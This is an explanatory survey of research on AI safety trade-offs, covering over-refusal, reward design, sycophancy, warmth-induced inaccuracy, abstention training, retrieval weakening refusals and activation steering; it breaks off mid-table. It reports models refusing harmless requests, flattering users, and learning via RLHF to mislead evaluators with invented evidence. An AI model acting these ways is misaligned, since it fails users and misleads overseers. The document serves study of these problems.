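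They also ran into an early form of over-refusal. A smaller model, pretrained on data with many safe replies, changed the subject far too often, and the overlap between its replies and human ones fell by about half. The proportions of ordinary and safe examples in the training data caused this over-caution, and adjusting them in fine-tuning removed most of it. The adjusted model's replies overlapped with human ones about as much as those of models trained on filtered data, and a classifier flagged only 0.2 per cent of them as unsafe, compared with more than 6 per cent for those models.

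### Preferences that pull against each other

Preference training gave developers a more flexible way to teach safety, because raters can compare any two replies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. For the first, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The researchers then trained preference models to score replies and used the scores as rewards when training the chatbot.

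A preference model trained mainly on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other set. Random guessing gets half of the comparisons right, so the model must have systematically preferred the wrong reply. The helpfulness data rewards answering the question, which a detailed plan for a bank robbery does. The harmlessness data rewards evasive replies, which are useless to someone who wants help with an essay.

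The way the researchers collected the data may have made the conflict worse. Because crowdworkers chose the more harmful reply at each turn, their conversations deteriorated. Bai and colleagues say this was good for exploring bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

Training on both sets together resolved much of the conflict. The preference models trained this way learned to favour helpful replies to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger models did better on both sets and depended less on the ratio between them. Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbots very helpful and much less harmful than chatbots trained only to be helpful.

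Preference training made small models worse on general language tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion weights improved on tests without worked examples in the prompt. An experiment on small models alone would have suggested that safety training damages general ability. Adding comparisons of summaries to the training data did not reduce the preference models' accuracy on summaries or conversations.

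### What happens when a reward adds two scores

If developers score helpfulness and safety separately, the simplest way to combine them is to add them:

reward = w × helpfulness + safety

The reward is w × helpfulness + safety, where both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a safety score of s, while a bare refusal has a helpfulness of 0 and a safety score of 1. The full answer gets a reward of w + s and the refusal gets 1, so the model learns to refuse whenever s is below 1 − w. If w is 0.5, it refuses whenever the full answer's safety score is below 0.5, but if w is 1.2, it answers every request, even when the answer's safety score is 0.

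The weight determines how much harm a given amount of help can offset, much like the ratio of damages in the refusal-threshold calculation. Changing it moves the model along a trade-off curve between helpfulness and safety. But no weight can correct a wrong safety score, for instance when the scorer has reacted to an alarming word in a harmless request.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless questions such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" The training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and many of those requests contain phrases such as "blow up". A model can fit these examples by learning what makes a request dangerous, or just by learning which words tend to come before a refusal. Either way, it will refuse to help someone blow up a house, but a model that relies on the words will also refuse to help with the balloon.

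Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* that the wording of the training replies affects what a model learns. A typical safety-training reply begins with a refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then gives reasons, such as the danger to other people. Kim and Kim took 256 such replies and made versions with only the statement, only the reasons, or both. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on each version, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers.

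The table shows how often two of the models then answered harmful requests and harmless requests that looked harmful, with two test sets for each kind of request. "Specific reasons" name the requested action instead of referring to "such a request".

| Model | Safety replies in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement and reasons | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
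| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasons only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Specific reasons only | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |
| Mistral-7B | Statement and reasons | 1% and 0% | 49% and 55% |
| Mistral-7B | Statement only | 5% and 1% | 56% and 53% |
| Mistral-7B | Reasons only | 4% and 6% | 75% and 77% |
| Mistral-7B | Specific reasons only | 6% and 8% | 83% and 85% |

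Models trained on reasons alone still declined most harmful requests. When asked how to blow up a house, Llama replied that it was illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help for any problems with the home. It explained in simple steps how to inflate a balloon.

Leaving out the statements made the models slightly less safe. On the second set of harmful requests, the share answered rose from 2 to 6 per cent for Llama and from 0 to 6 per cent for Mistral. When Kim and Kim used a different model as the judge, the two kinds of training differed by at most 3 percentage points, and neither was consistently safer. On four further sets, which included requests disguised to get past safety training, the average rates were within a percentage point of each other. Because safety fell so little and there were so many fewer false refusals, the change looks much more like a shift of the trade-off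 curve than a move along it.

Moving the statement from the beginning of the reply to the end raised the share of harmless requests that Llama answered from 39 to 60 per cent in one case and from 41 to 54 per cent in the other. A likely reason is that an opening apology commits the model to refusing before it writes anything about the request.

Starting every reply the same way made Llama answer fewer harmless requests, even when the opening was not a refusal. When Kim and Kim added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every reply in the reasons-only safety data, Llama answered only 44 and 46 per cent of the harmless requests in the two test sets. When replies combined a refusal statement with reasons, using 15 different statements instead of one raised the figures to 55 per cent on both sets, which was still lower than with reasons alone. A fixed opening seems to make it easier for the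 model to link certain words to a standard reply.

To test this link directly, they added refusal statements only to replies to requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 per cent of harmless requests containing it, such as requests for photography tips, down from 88 per cent. With each of the other four words they tried, the model also refused more harmless requests containing that word. The effect partly spread to requests without the chosen word. The model answered 60 per cent of requests containing "money" before the change, 36 per cent when "money" was the chosen word, and 42 per cent when it was any of the others.

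Kim and Kim found the same overall pattern with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models with about 70 billion weights. They fine-tuned pretrained models so they could control the safety data. Commercial chatbots go through much more training, of several kinds, so the size of the effect in those systems is unknown.

### Judging the reply instead of the request

Refusal training usually depends on judging whether a request is harmful, which is hard when the same information has both innocent and dangerous uses. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. The model fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

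Their alternative, safe-completion training, is based on judging the reply. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without dangerous details, and a refusal with a reason and safer alternatives. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to focus mainly on whether a reply would make a harmful act substantially easier. For instance, the model can explain in general terms how car thieves work, but it can't give detailed instructions. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse.

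In the next stage of training, the reward multiplies the two scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining the danger or suggesting a safe alternative. The table compares this reward with a sum in which helpfulness counts double, using invented scores for a request that the model cannot safely answer in full.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product |
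| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.40 |
| Answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.45 |

Adding the helpfulness and safety scores ranks the dangerous full answer above the refusal with alternatives. Multiplying them gives the dangerous answer a total of zero, however helpful it is, because its safety score is zero. A bare refusal also gets zero, so a safe reply must offer something useful to score higher. Even with multiplication, a helpful answer with a minor violation can outscore a safe but less helpful reply, as the last row shows.

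Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other respects. The tests used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and a model graded the replies.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. Replies to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour were slightly less safe, though the researchers think the additional failures were less severe. In the comparison with o3, GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher on safety when intent was unclear and 10 points higher when it was malicious.

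The models' unsafe replies tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent.

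OpenAI designed and ran these tests on its own models. The experiment changed both the example replies and the reward, so it does not show how much of the gain came from multiplying the scores. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a different approach, which keeps the existing boundary between answering and refusing but steers refusals towards explanations and alternatives.

Judging a model's reply could also make safety more consistent between dialogue and summarisation. Models have refused harmful material less reliably when asked to summarise it than when asked about it directly. A rule about the model's output can apply equally to both tasks.

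### Does safety have to cost helpfulness?

OpenAI's controlled experiment is good evidence against the claim that making a model safer always makes it less helpful. It compared a refusal-trained model with a safe-completion model that had the same design and the same amount of safety training. On prompts with unclear intent, the safe-completion model scored higher on both safety and helpfulness, so the refusal-trained model had not reached a universal limit on how safe and helpful a model can be at once.

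The size of the gain depends partly on what counts as help. The automatic grader scored responses from 1 to 4, giving a bare refusal 1, general safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3. Scores improved most on malicious prompts, by more than a point. A model can raise its score by a point by explaining a refusal or suggesting an alternative, without giving these users what they asked for.

The average helpfulness scores also miss some cases where people lose useful help, because Yuan and colleagues included only replies that the grader considered safe. A full answer from o3 might give a licensed fireworks technician exactly the ignition details she needs, but if the grader marks it as unsafe, it is excluded from o3's average. GPT-5 responded to a request of this kind by withholding the details and recommending industry standards and the manufacturer's data, which would count as safe and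 partly helpful.

The outside reviewers compared all replies, safe or unsafe, so this gap does not affect their verdict, and they still found the safe-completion model more helpful overall. Across the whole set of prompts, better explanations and alternatives apparently made up for the missing details. The technician, though, still goes without those details as long as her request cannot be distinguished from an attacker's.

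## Experiments on making models more agreeable

Preference training can unintentionally make a chatbot sycophantic. Deliberately making a chatbot friendlier may have a similar effect, because a warm manner can make it less likely to contradict the user.

### From raters' tastes to a model's habits

A preference model has only the raters' choices to learn from, so any mistake they make regularly becomes part of the chatbot's reward.

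Suppose a user states a false belief about a medicine, and raters compare a correction with a fluent reply that agrees. Raters who know the facts choose the correction. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the others, who can judge only the writing, prefer the reply that agrees. If 30 per cent of raters know the facts, the correction wins 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58 per cent of comparisons. If only 10 per cent do, it wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46 per cent, and the preference model learns to score the false reply higher. Further training on these scores could make a chatbot agree almost every time, even though raters split only 54 to 46, because it gets the most reward by always writing the higher-scoring kind of reply.

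Real raters often work under time limits. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed replies that were assertive, long or flattering. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training.)

### What raters and preference models chose

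Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, with Llama 2 the worst affected. The chatbots also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if they claimed to dislike it. This last test is the closest to summarising, since the prompt contained the whole text and only the user's remark about it changed.

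To find out whether raters were responsible, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a formula to the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ (phi) is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α (alpha) is the weight of that feature, and σ (sigma) converts the total into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.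 Raters also favoured truthful replies, which conflicts with their preference for agreement only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues then tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. For each, they generated thousands of replies that agreed with the user and kept the most convincing. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored this reply above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false reply higher 45 per cent of the time. Much of its apparent preference for agreement therefore probably came from favouring fuller answers.

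Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Their mistakes probably came from not being able to tell which reply was right, since they were judging somebody else's belief and flattery can hardly explain the errors.

Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as it was trained against this preference model with reinforcement learning. But when Sharma and colleagues used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the earlier training stages must have contributed.

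*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer analysis, suggests that some groups of raters prefer agreement more than others. It also points out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. The researchers had a language model grade three sets of comparisons for how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

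| Source of comparisons | Margin, all claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena, a public voting site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

On Chatbot Arena, voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims of this kind, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. The groups differed in who they were, what they judged and which replies they saw, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these comparisons. Still, if some raters do not reward misplaced agreement, models need not learn it from preference training.

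### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes a model better at persuading evaluators than at being right. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

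For the story questions, the researchers tried two preference models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a specialised one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task | Rise in outputs judged correct | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
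| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, general preference model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, specialised preference model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' actual accuracy. Before training, their arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and the evidence they invented was more believable. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and the code was harder to read.

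However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code gave the model only about the first 480. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories contained too little information to answer the question. The preference models did not receive the stories, so they could reward an argument only for how good it sounded.

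Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general preference model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer chatbot and had it reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on access to the full text. They did not repeat the human judgements or rerun the other two versions, but they found that about 30 per cent of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

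The original result is therefore evidence mainly about an extreme case, in which neither the chatbot nor its judge has the facts, so training can reward only persuasion. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary preference training misleads people. When both the chatbot and the judge had the facts, training with the same kind of reward made the chatbot more accurate.

### Training for warmth

Sycophancy can also increase without any raters, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Their experiment, published in *Nature*, began with 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations with people. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. It was instructed to keep the meaning and facts the same.

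The researchers fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. They measured warmth with a score based on whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". People also rated the fine-tuned models as warmer.

They then compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, so even a rise of 5 points could be large in relative terms. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human grades.

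Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals, averaged over models and question sets.

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models |
| --- | --- |
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question with admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
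| Question with a false belief | 11 points |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Anger, happiness and closeness to the model did not significantly change the gap. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user expressed no belief, so only about a third of the 11-point gap for false beliefs comes from extra sycophancy. The rest is a more general loss of accuracy, which "telling people what they want to hear" does not obviously explain.

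### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can make a model less capable overall, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the warm models on broad knowledge and school mathematics. These models scored about as well as the originals, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

The researchers also trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of the conditions. This is the strongest evidence that warmth caused the extra errors, because the cold models were trained on conversations rewritten by the same kind of process and fine-tuned in the same way. The two styles may still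 have differed in other ways, such as directness.

The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained more errors. But the error rate differed by only about 0.3 points per 100 characters. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found that it rose by 7.0 points, down from 7.4.

Finally, they left three models unchanged and used the prompt to tell them to be warm. This also tended to reduce accuracy, but by less and not as consistently. The largest drops came when the user stated a false belief, up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

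The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did, so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the drop in truthfulness. But refusal is only one part of safety. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models correctly dismiss the idea that coughing prevents a heart attack, while a warm model might call it fascinating that coughing can sometimes bring relief. Someone with chest pain could act on that reply, which makes it an instance of the impostor effect.

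### Advice that people like too much

The warmth experiment used questions with known answers, but people also ask chatbots for advice about arguments with friends or partners. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one case that The Decoder describes, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

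The study also included three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people thought they were wrong, then read a reply that either agreed or disagreed with them. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to affirm their actions or not.

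| Effect of the agreeable replies | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

Participants trusted the agreeable model more and were more willing to use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person less often, which may be one reason participants became less willing to apologise or make amends.

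These ratings came from the people receiving the advice, whereas the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study judged replies to someone else. A developer who trains on users' own ratings is therefore likely to reward agreement, which may help explain the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. But the advantage in quality was only about half a point on a seven-point scale in the live conversations, so a developer could give it up without making a chatbot that people dislike.

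Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not whether they actually apologised. Their standard for good advice came partly from Reddit votes and professional columnists, and they note that it probably reflects American norms. The study shows that agreeable advice changes how people judge themselves, but it can't show that the advice was false in the way a wrong medical answer is.

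### Does warmth have to cost accuracy?

Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warmer will have the same effect. Their five models all date from 2024, and they used only one method to make them warmer, fine-tuning on rewritten replies. Commercial developers may use more elaborate training. Messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may also be rare in practice. On the other hand, the training conversations were fairly ordinary, and a companionship app might train on much more emotional ones.

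Training on the rewritten replies rewarded only a warm tone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They say it is an open question whether either approach would preserve both properties. One way to reward both would be to multiply the two scores, as OpenAI did with helpfulness and safety, so that a warm but false reply scores zero.

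How developers define warmth may matter as much as how they combine the scores. Many now replace human raters with a language model that applies written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write such criteria for 20 values they had selected as likely to encourage sycophancy, including supportiveness and empathy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the request had not mentioned agreement.

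They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to show each value or its opposite. The copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, against 36.9 per cent for those trained towards the opposites and 37.9 per cent for a version with a neutral judge. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went both ways. Training for a pleasant quality therefore does not always increase sycophancy, and the increase was small even for values selected to produce it. The experiment did not test whether criteria that reward supportive corrections would remove this increase.

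Newer models also vary widely in how readily they agree with users when they should not. In a separate test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a message designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 points on average, but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. Without any profile, the models' rates already ranged from 0.2 to 47.9 per cent. The researchers did not measure how warm the replies were, so the models with low rates could be both warm and accurate, or simply blunt.

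## Experiments on making models more truthful

Warmth training made models less accurate but did not weaken their refusals. Some methods for making models more truthful improve accuracy but weaken refusals. Others reduce false answers by making a model decline more questions, including some it would have answered correctly.

### Teaching a model new facts

If a model lacks a fact, an obvious remedy is to fine-tune it on that fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how this affects the model's existing knowledge. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To measure that knowledge, they put each question to the model in ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the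 case for 36 per cent of the facts.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size but with different shares of facts the model did not already know. The test questions were about facts outside the training sets, so each copy had to rely on what the model had learned in pretraining. Each copy also had to answer every question, so any fall in accuracy meant more false answers.

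The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had barely reduced accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned both, and accuracy had dropped. The drop was largest when every fact in the training set was unknown, with accuracy falling from 37.5 per cent at the peak to 25.8 per cent. On questions that the model had answered reliably before fine-tuning, it fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent.

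A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned from the training set, each divided by the size of the set. If half of the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 41 per cent, and one that has learned both halves about 36 per cent. The measured score for such a set peaked at 43.0 per cent and fell to 38.8 per cent after 50 passes, a drop of about the same size.

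The damage also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founder of an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns more generally to give answers that its knowledge does not support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence for a related explanation, which is that after learning new facts, a model gives the new answers a higher probability even in unrelated contexts.

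Developers can prevent most of the damage by stopping the training early or by removing unknown facts from the training set. But either way, the model fails to learn most of the new facts, so developers still face a trade-off between adding facts this way and keeping the old ones accurate. The experiment tested only one model, and only on short answers.

### Training a model to admit ignorance

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answer to every unknown training question with "I don't know". The table shows the results for all the test questions when half of the training questions were unknown. The second model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions, with an accuracy of 61.8 per cent, and its figures in the table are calculated from these percentages.

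| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The second model gave far fewer wrong answers, but also about 7 fewer right answers per 100 questions. It would therefore rank below the first on a test that counts only right answers. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, it would rank higher if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about a fifth of a point.

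Extra training no longer made the model's answers less accurate. Gekhman and colleagues cite a study by Kang and colleagues that may explain this. In that study, when a fine-tuned model was asked a question it could not answer, its reply resembled the replies to unknown questions in its training data. A model trained on specific answers to such questions will tend to guess, while one trained on "I don't know" will tend to abstain.

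The totals in the table do not show whether the lost right answers were withheld or replaced with wrong ones. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that abstention training can make some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, as well as lead the model to withhold some of each. If the training in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment only made the model withhold answers, about 84 per cent of the withheld answers would have been wrong. If the model had withheld answers at random, 57 per cent of them would have been wrong, so on this assumption it was fairly selective.

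A developer can also penalise wrong answers during reinforcement learning. *Honesty over Accuracy*, a 2025 paper on "reinforced hesitation", does this and treats abstaining as a separate action. The method trains several versions of a model with different penalties, so a hospital could choose a more cautious version than a quiz app would.

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and show only the answers for which its confidence passes a threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compared such a filter with a trained selector on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On average the selector let through more answers and a smaller share of them were wrong, so the filter had not reached the best possible trade-off between answering often and answering correctly. However, the training budget was small and this was the paper's clearest result, so it may not hold for other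 kinds of question.

Other training can undo some of these gains. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at abstaining. The reinforcement learning stage, which used answers that a program can check, caused the decline in abstention. Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts this result if the reward gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

### Supplying documents

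In retrieval, a program searches a collection such as Wikipedia for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can then take the answer from the passages instead of relying on its training, which makes the task more like summarising. Developers can also correct or update the collection without retraining the model.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can greatly improve accuracy. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five fairly small open models 1,000 harmless questions. The models answered 4 to 10 per cent correctly without documents and 82 to 92 per cent correctly with documents that contained the answer. When the useful documents were limited and mixed with distracting ones, the figure was only 20 to 33 per cent, so accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the search.

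An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* that models answering from reliable documents are often no safer than models answering without them. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five related paragraphs from Wikipedia, and used another model to judge the replies. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with the paragraphs, with large increases in unsafe replies. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe replies rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from 7 to all 16.

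Harmful documents explain only part of the increase. Two models checked the paragraphs and found a harmful answer in 5.3 per cent of the sets. The table shows how often five of the models gave an unsafe reply.

| Model | No documents | Documents judged safe | Documents judged unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
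| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents made an unsafe reply much more likely, but they were so rare that about 82 per cent of Llama-3-8B's unsafe replies followed safe documents.

An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and saw two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as using a document on how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases, it added harmful material from its training, even though it was instructed to use only the documents.

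They suspect that safety training includes few tasks that require answering from sources, so refusal behaviour does not carry over to such tasks. This would fit the earlier finding that models refuse harmful material less reliably when asked to summarise it. But they did not test this explanation. Their two conditions differed in both the instructions and the documents, so the instruction to answer from documents may have made the models more likely to reply.

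### Which documents weaken refusals

Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated some of these possible causes. They asked their five models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. They counted a reply as unsafe if at least two of three automatic judges flagged it.

Every model gave unsafe replies most often when the documents contained the answer. When the documents covered the same topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Phi gave unsafe replies slightly more often than without documents, and Qwen clearly more often. These results only partly confirm An and colleagues' findings. One possible reason is that some of the paragraphs their judges passed as safe contained part of an answer.

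All five models were safest with unrelated documents, so a longer prompt alone is not enough to weaken refusals. But they were safest partly because they replied that the documents lacked the information, which is abstention rather than refusal. A model that abstained might answer if a later search found the right document.

Whether a model complies with a harmful request may depend more on a document's topic than on its stance. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that even relevant pages arguing against a harmful request increased harmful compliance by 25 per cent on average across eight models.

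A model can also seem safe because it is bad at using documents. Gemma-7B, the one model in the table that became slightly safer with harmless documents, declined 22.2 per cent of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents supplied and answered only 42.5 per cent correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the most of these questions correctly, 77.8 per cent, and was also the safest of the eleven models when answering harmful questions with documents. A model can therefore use documents well without becoming much less safe.

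Safety tests without documents are a poor guide to how a model will behave when it is given documents. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, the Qwen model was the third safest of five without documents, but the least safe when the documents contained the answer.

### Steering a model away from false answers

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it generates text. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which successive layers update. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. For example, in "Marie Curie moved to Paris. She", a head might carry information about Curie to "She".

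A steering direction is a list of numbers that researchers add to this activity:

new activity = old activity + α × direction

The strength α (alpha) sets how much of a direction to add, and a negative value subtracts it. If adding the direction makes false answers more likely, subtracting it may make them less likely.

Mahmoud and colleagues found such a direction in Llama-3-8B by training a small add-on on wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They then measured accuracy on other TruthfulQA questions and how often harmful requests from the AdvBench and StrongReject datasets led to an unsafe reply.

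| Strength (α) | Right on TruthfulQA | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on StrongReject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
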